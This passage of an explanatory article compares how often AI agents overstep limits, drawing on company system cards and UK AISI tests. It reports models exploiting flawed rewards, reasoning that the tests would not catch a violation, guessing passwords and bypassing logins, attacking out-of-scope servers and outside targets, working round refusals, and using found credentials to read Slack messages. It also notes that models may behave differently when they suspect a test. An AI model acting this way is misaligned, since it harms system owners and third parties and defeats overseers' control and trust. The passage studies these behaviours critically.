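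Anthropic measured actions in other tests, but without the branch. In one scenario, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus 4.6, which took such an action in 21% of runs. In coding tasks that the agent couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that the models differed on the coding tasks mainly because some had learned to exploit flawed rewards more than others.

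### What flawed environments teach

Training environments can also teach models to ignore limits. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training runs for biased reasoning, a classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In one example, it recognised that force-quitting a program broke the instructions, but noted that the grading covered only the file's final state.

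Some computer-use tasks accidentally resembled alignment environments because flaws had made their intended solutions unavailable, but they did not reward the agent for stopping. Mythos 5 guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and bypassed logins, and it justified such acts by noting that the websites were simulated. This behavior occurred in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Both the behavior and biased reasoning overall became less common during training, so Anthropic found no clear sign that the rewards were strengthening either.

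An experiment with Opus 4.8 gives stronger evidence that learning to exploit rewards in training can make a model more willing to take harmful actions in other settings. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of the model in environments that encouraged it to exploit flawed rewards. It then built a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did.

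This makes it more plausible that good lessons spread too. But a good lesson such as "leave the user's edits in place" applies to few tasks, while an agent can apply "do whatever gets the reward" to any task.

### Many limits at once

OpenAI took a broader approach with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI then tested whether the model also avoided such behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The company wrote the first two tests in the table after Astra's training had ended.

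| Overstep | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an out-of-scope server that holds the answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unauthorised transaction in office work | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive action in office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Severity-3 or higher flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

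(The office results are for models without OpenAI's usual policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The first three rows are at maximum reasoning effort.)

The server test resembles the import agent's situation. OpenAI took very hard security exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned target. OpenAI built no training environments to imitate this test, so Astra's restraint is decent evidence that some of what it learned in training carried over. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of runs, so it usually failed the exercise rather than use the forbidden route.

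The cause is again unclear, because OpenAI also changed the pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning. The improvement was also uneven, since the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials in the simulated coding work. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission. Using credentials that an agent happens to find may be especially hard to train away because it so often gets the job done.

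Astra may also behave better because it more often suspects it is being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the cases where either model showed this awareness hardly changed the result. Astra had 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol with those cases excluded and 53% fewer with them included. However, this check can't exclude cases where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

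The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra's training therefore worked far better when the instructions spelled out the limit, but most users of coding agents never list forbidden actions. The published summary gives no rate for Sol, so it doesn't show whether Astra improved on Sol in this setting.

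### Self-reported figures

Apart from the UK AISI result, all the figures in this section come from the companies that trained the models. They also wrote the tests, chose which models to compare and usually used their own models to judge the results. OpenAI has not published the task set or margin of error for its avoidance scores, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released the environments. Both companies had an interest in showing that their newest models behave better, although they published some findings that count against them, including Sol's overstepping and Anthropic's mistake with Mythos 5.

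METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. The investigation could test Anthropic's account of what happened. Testing its account of the training would also require access to the two branches of Mythos 5, because independent benchmarks of overstepping normally measure only the finished model.

OpenAI also tests one useful precaution, asking the user for confirmation during computer use. Sol scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the type of action, but these scores don't cover other precautions, such as making a backup. Anthropic's penalty for unnecessary questions could discourage an agent from asking, but Anthropic doesn't say which questions count as unnecessary.
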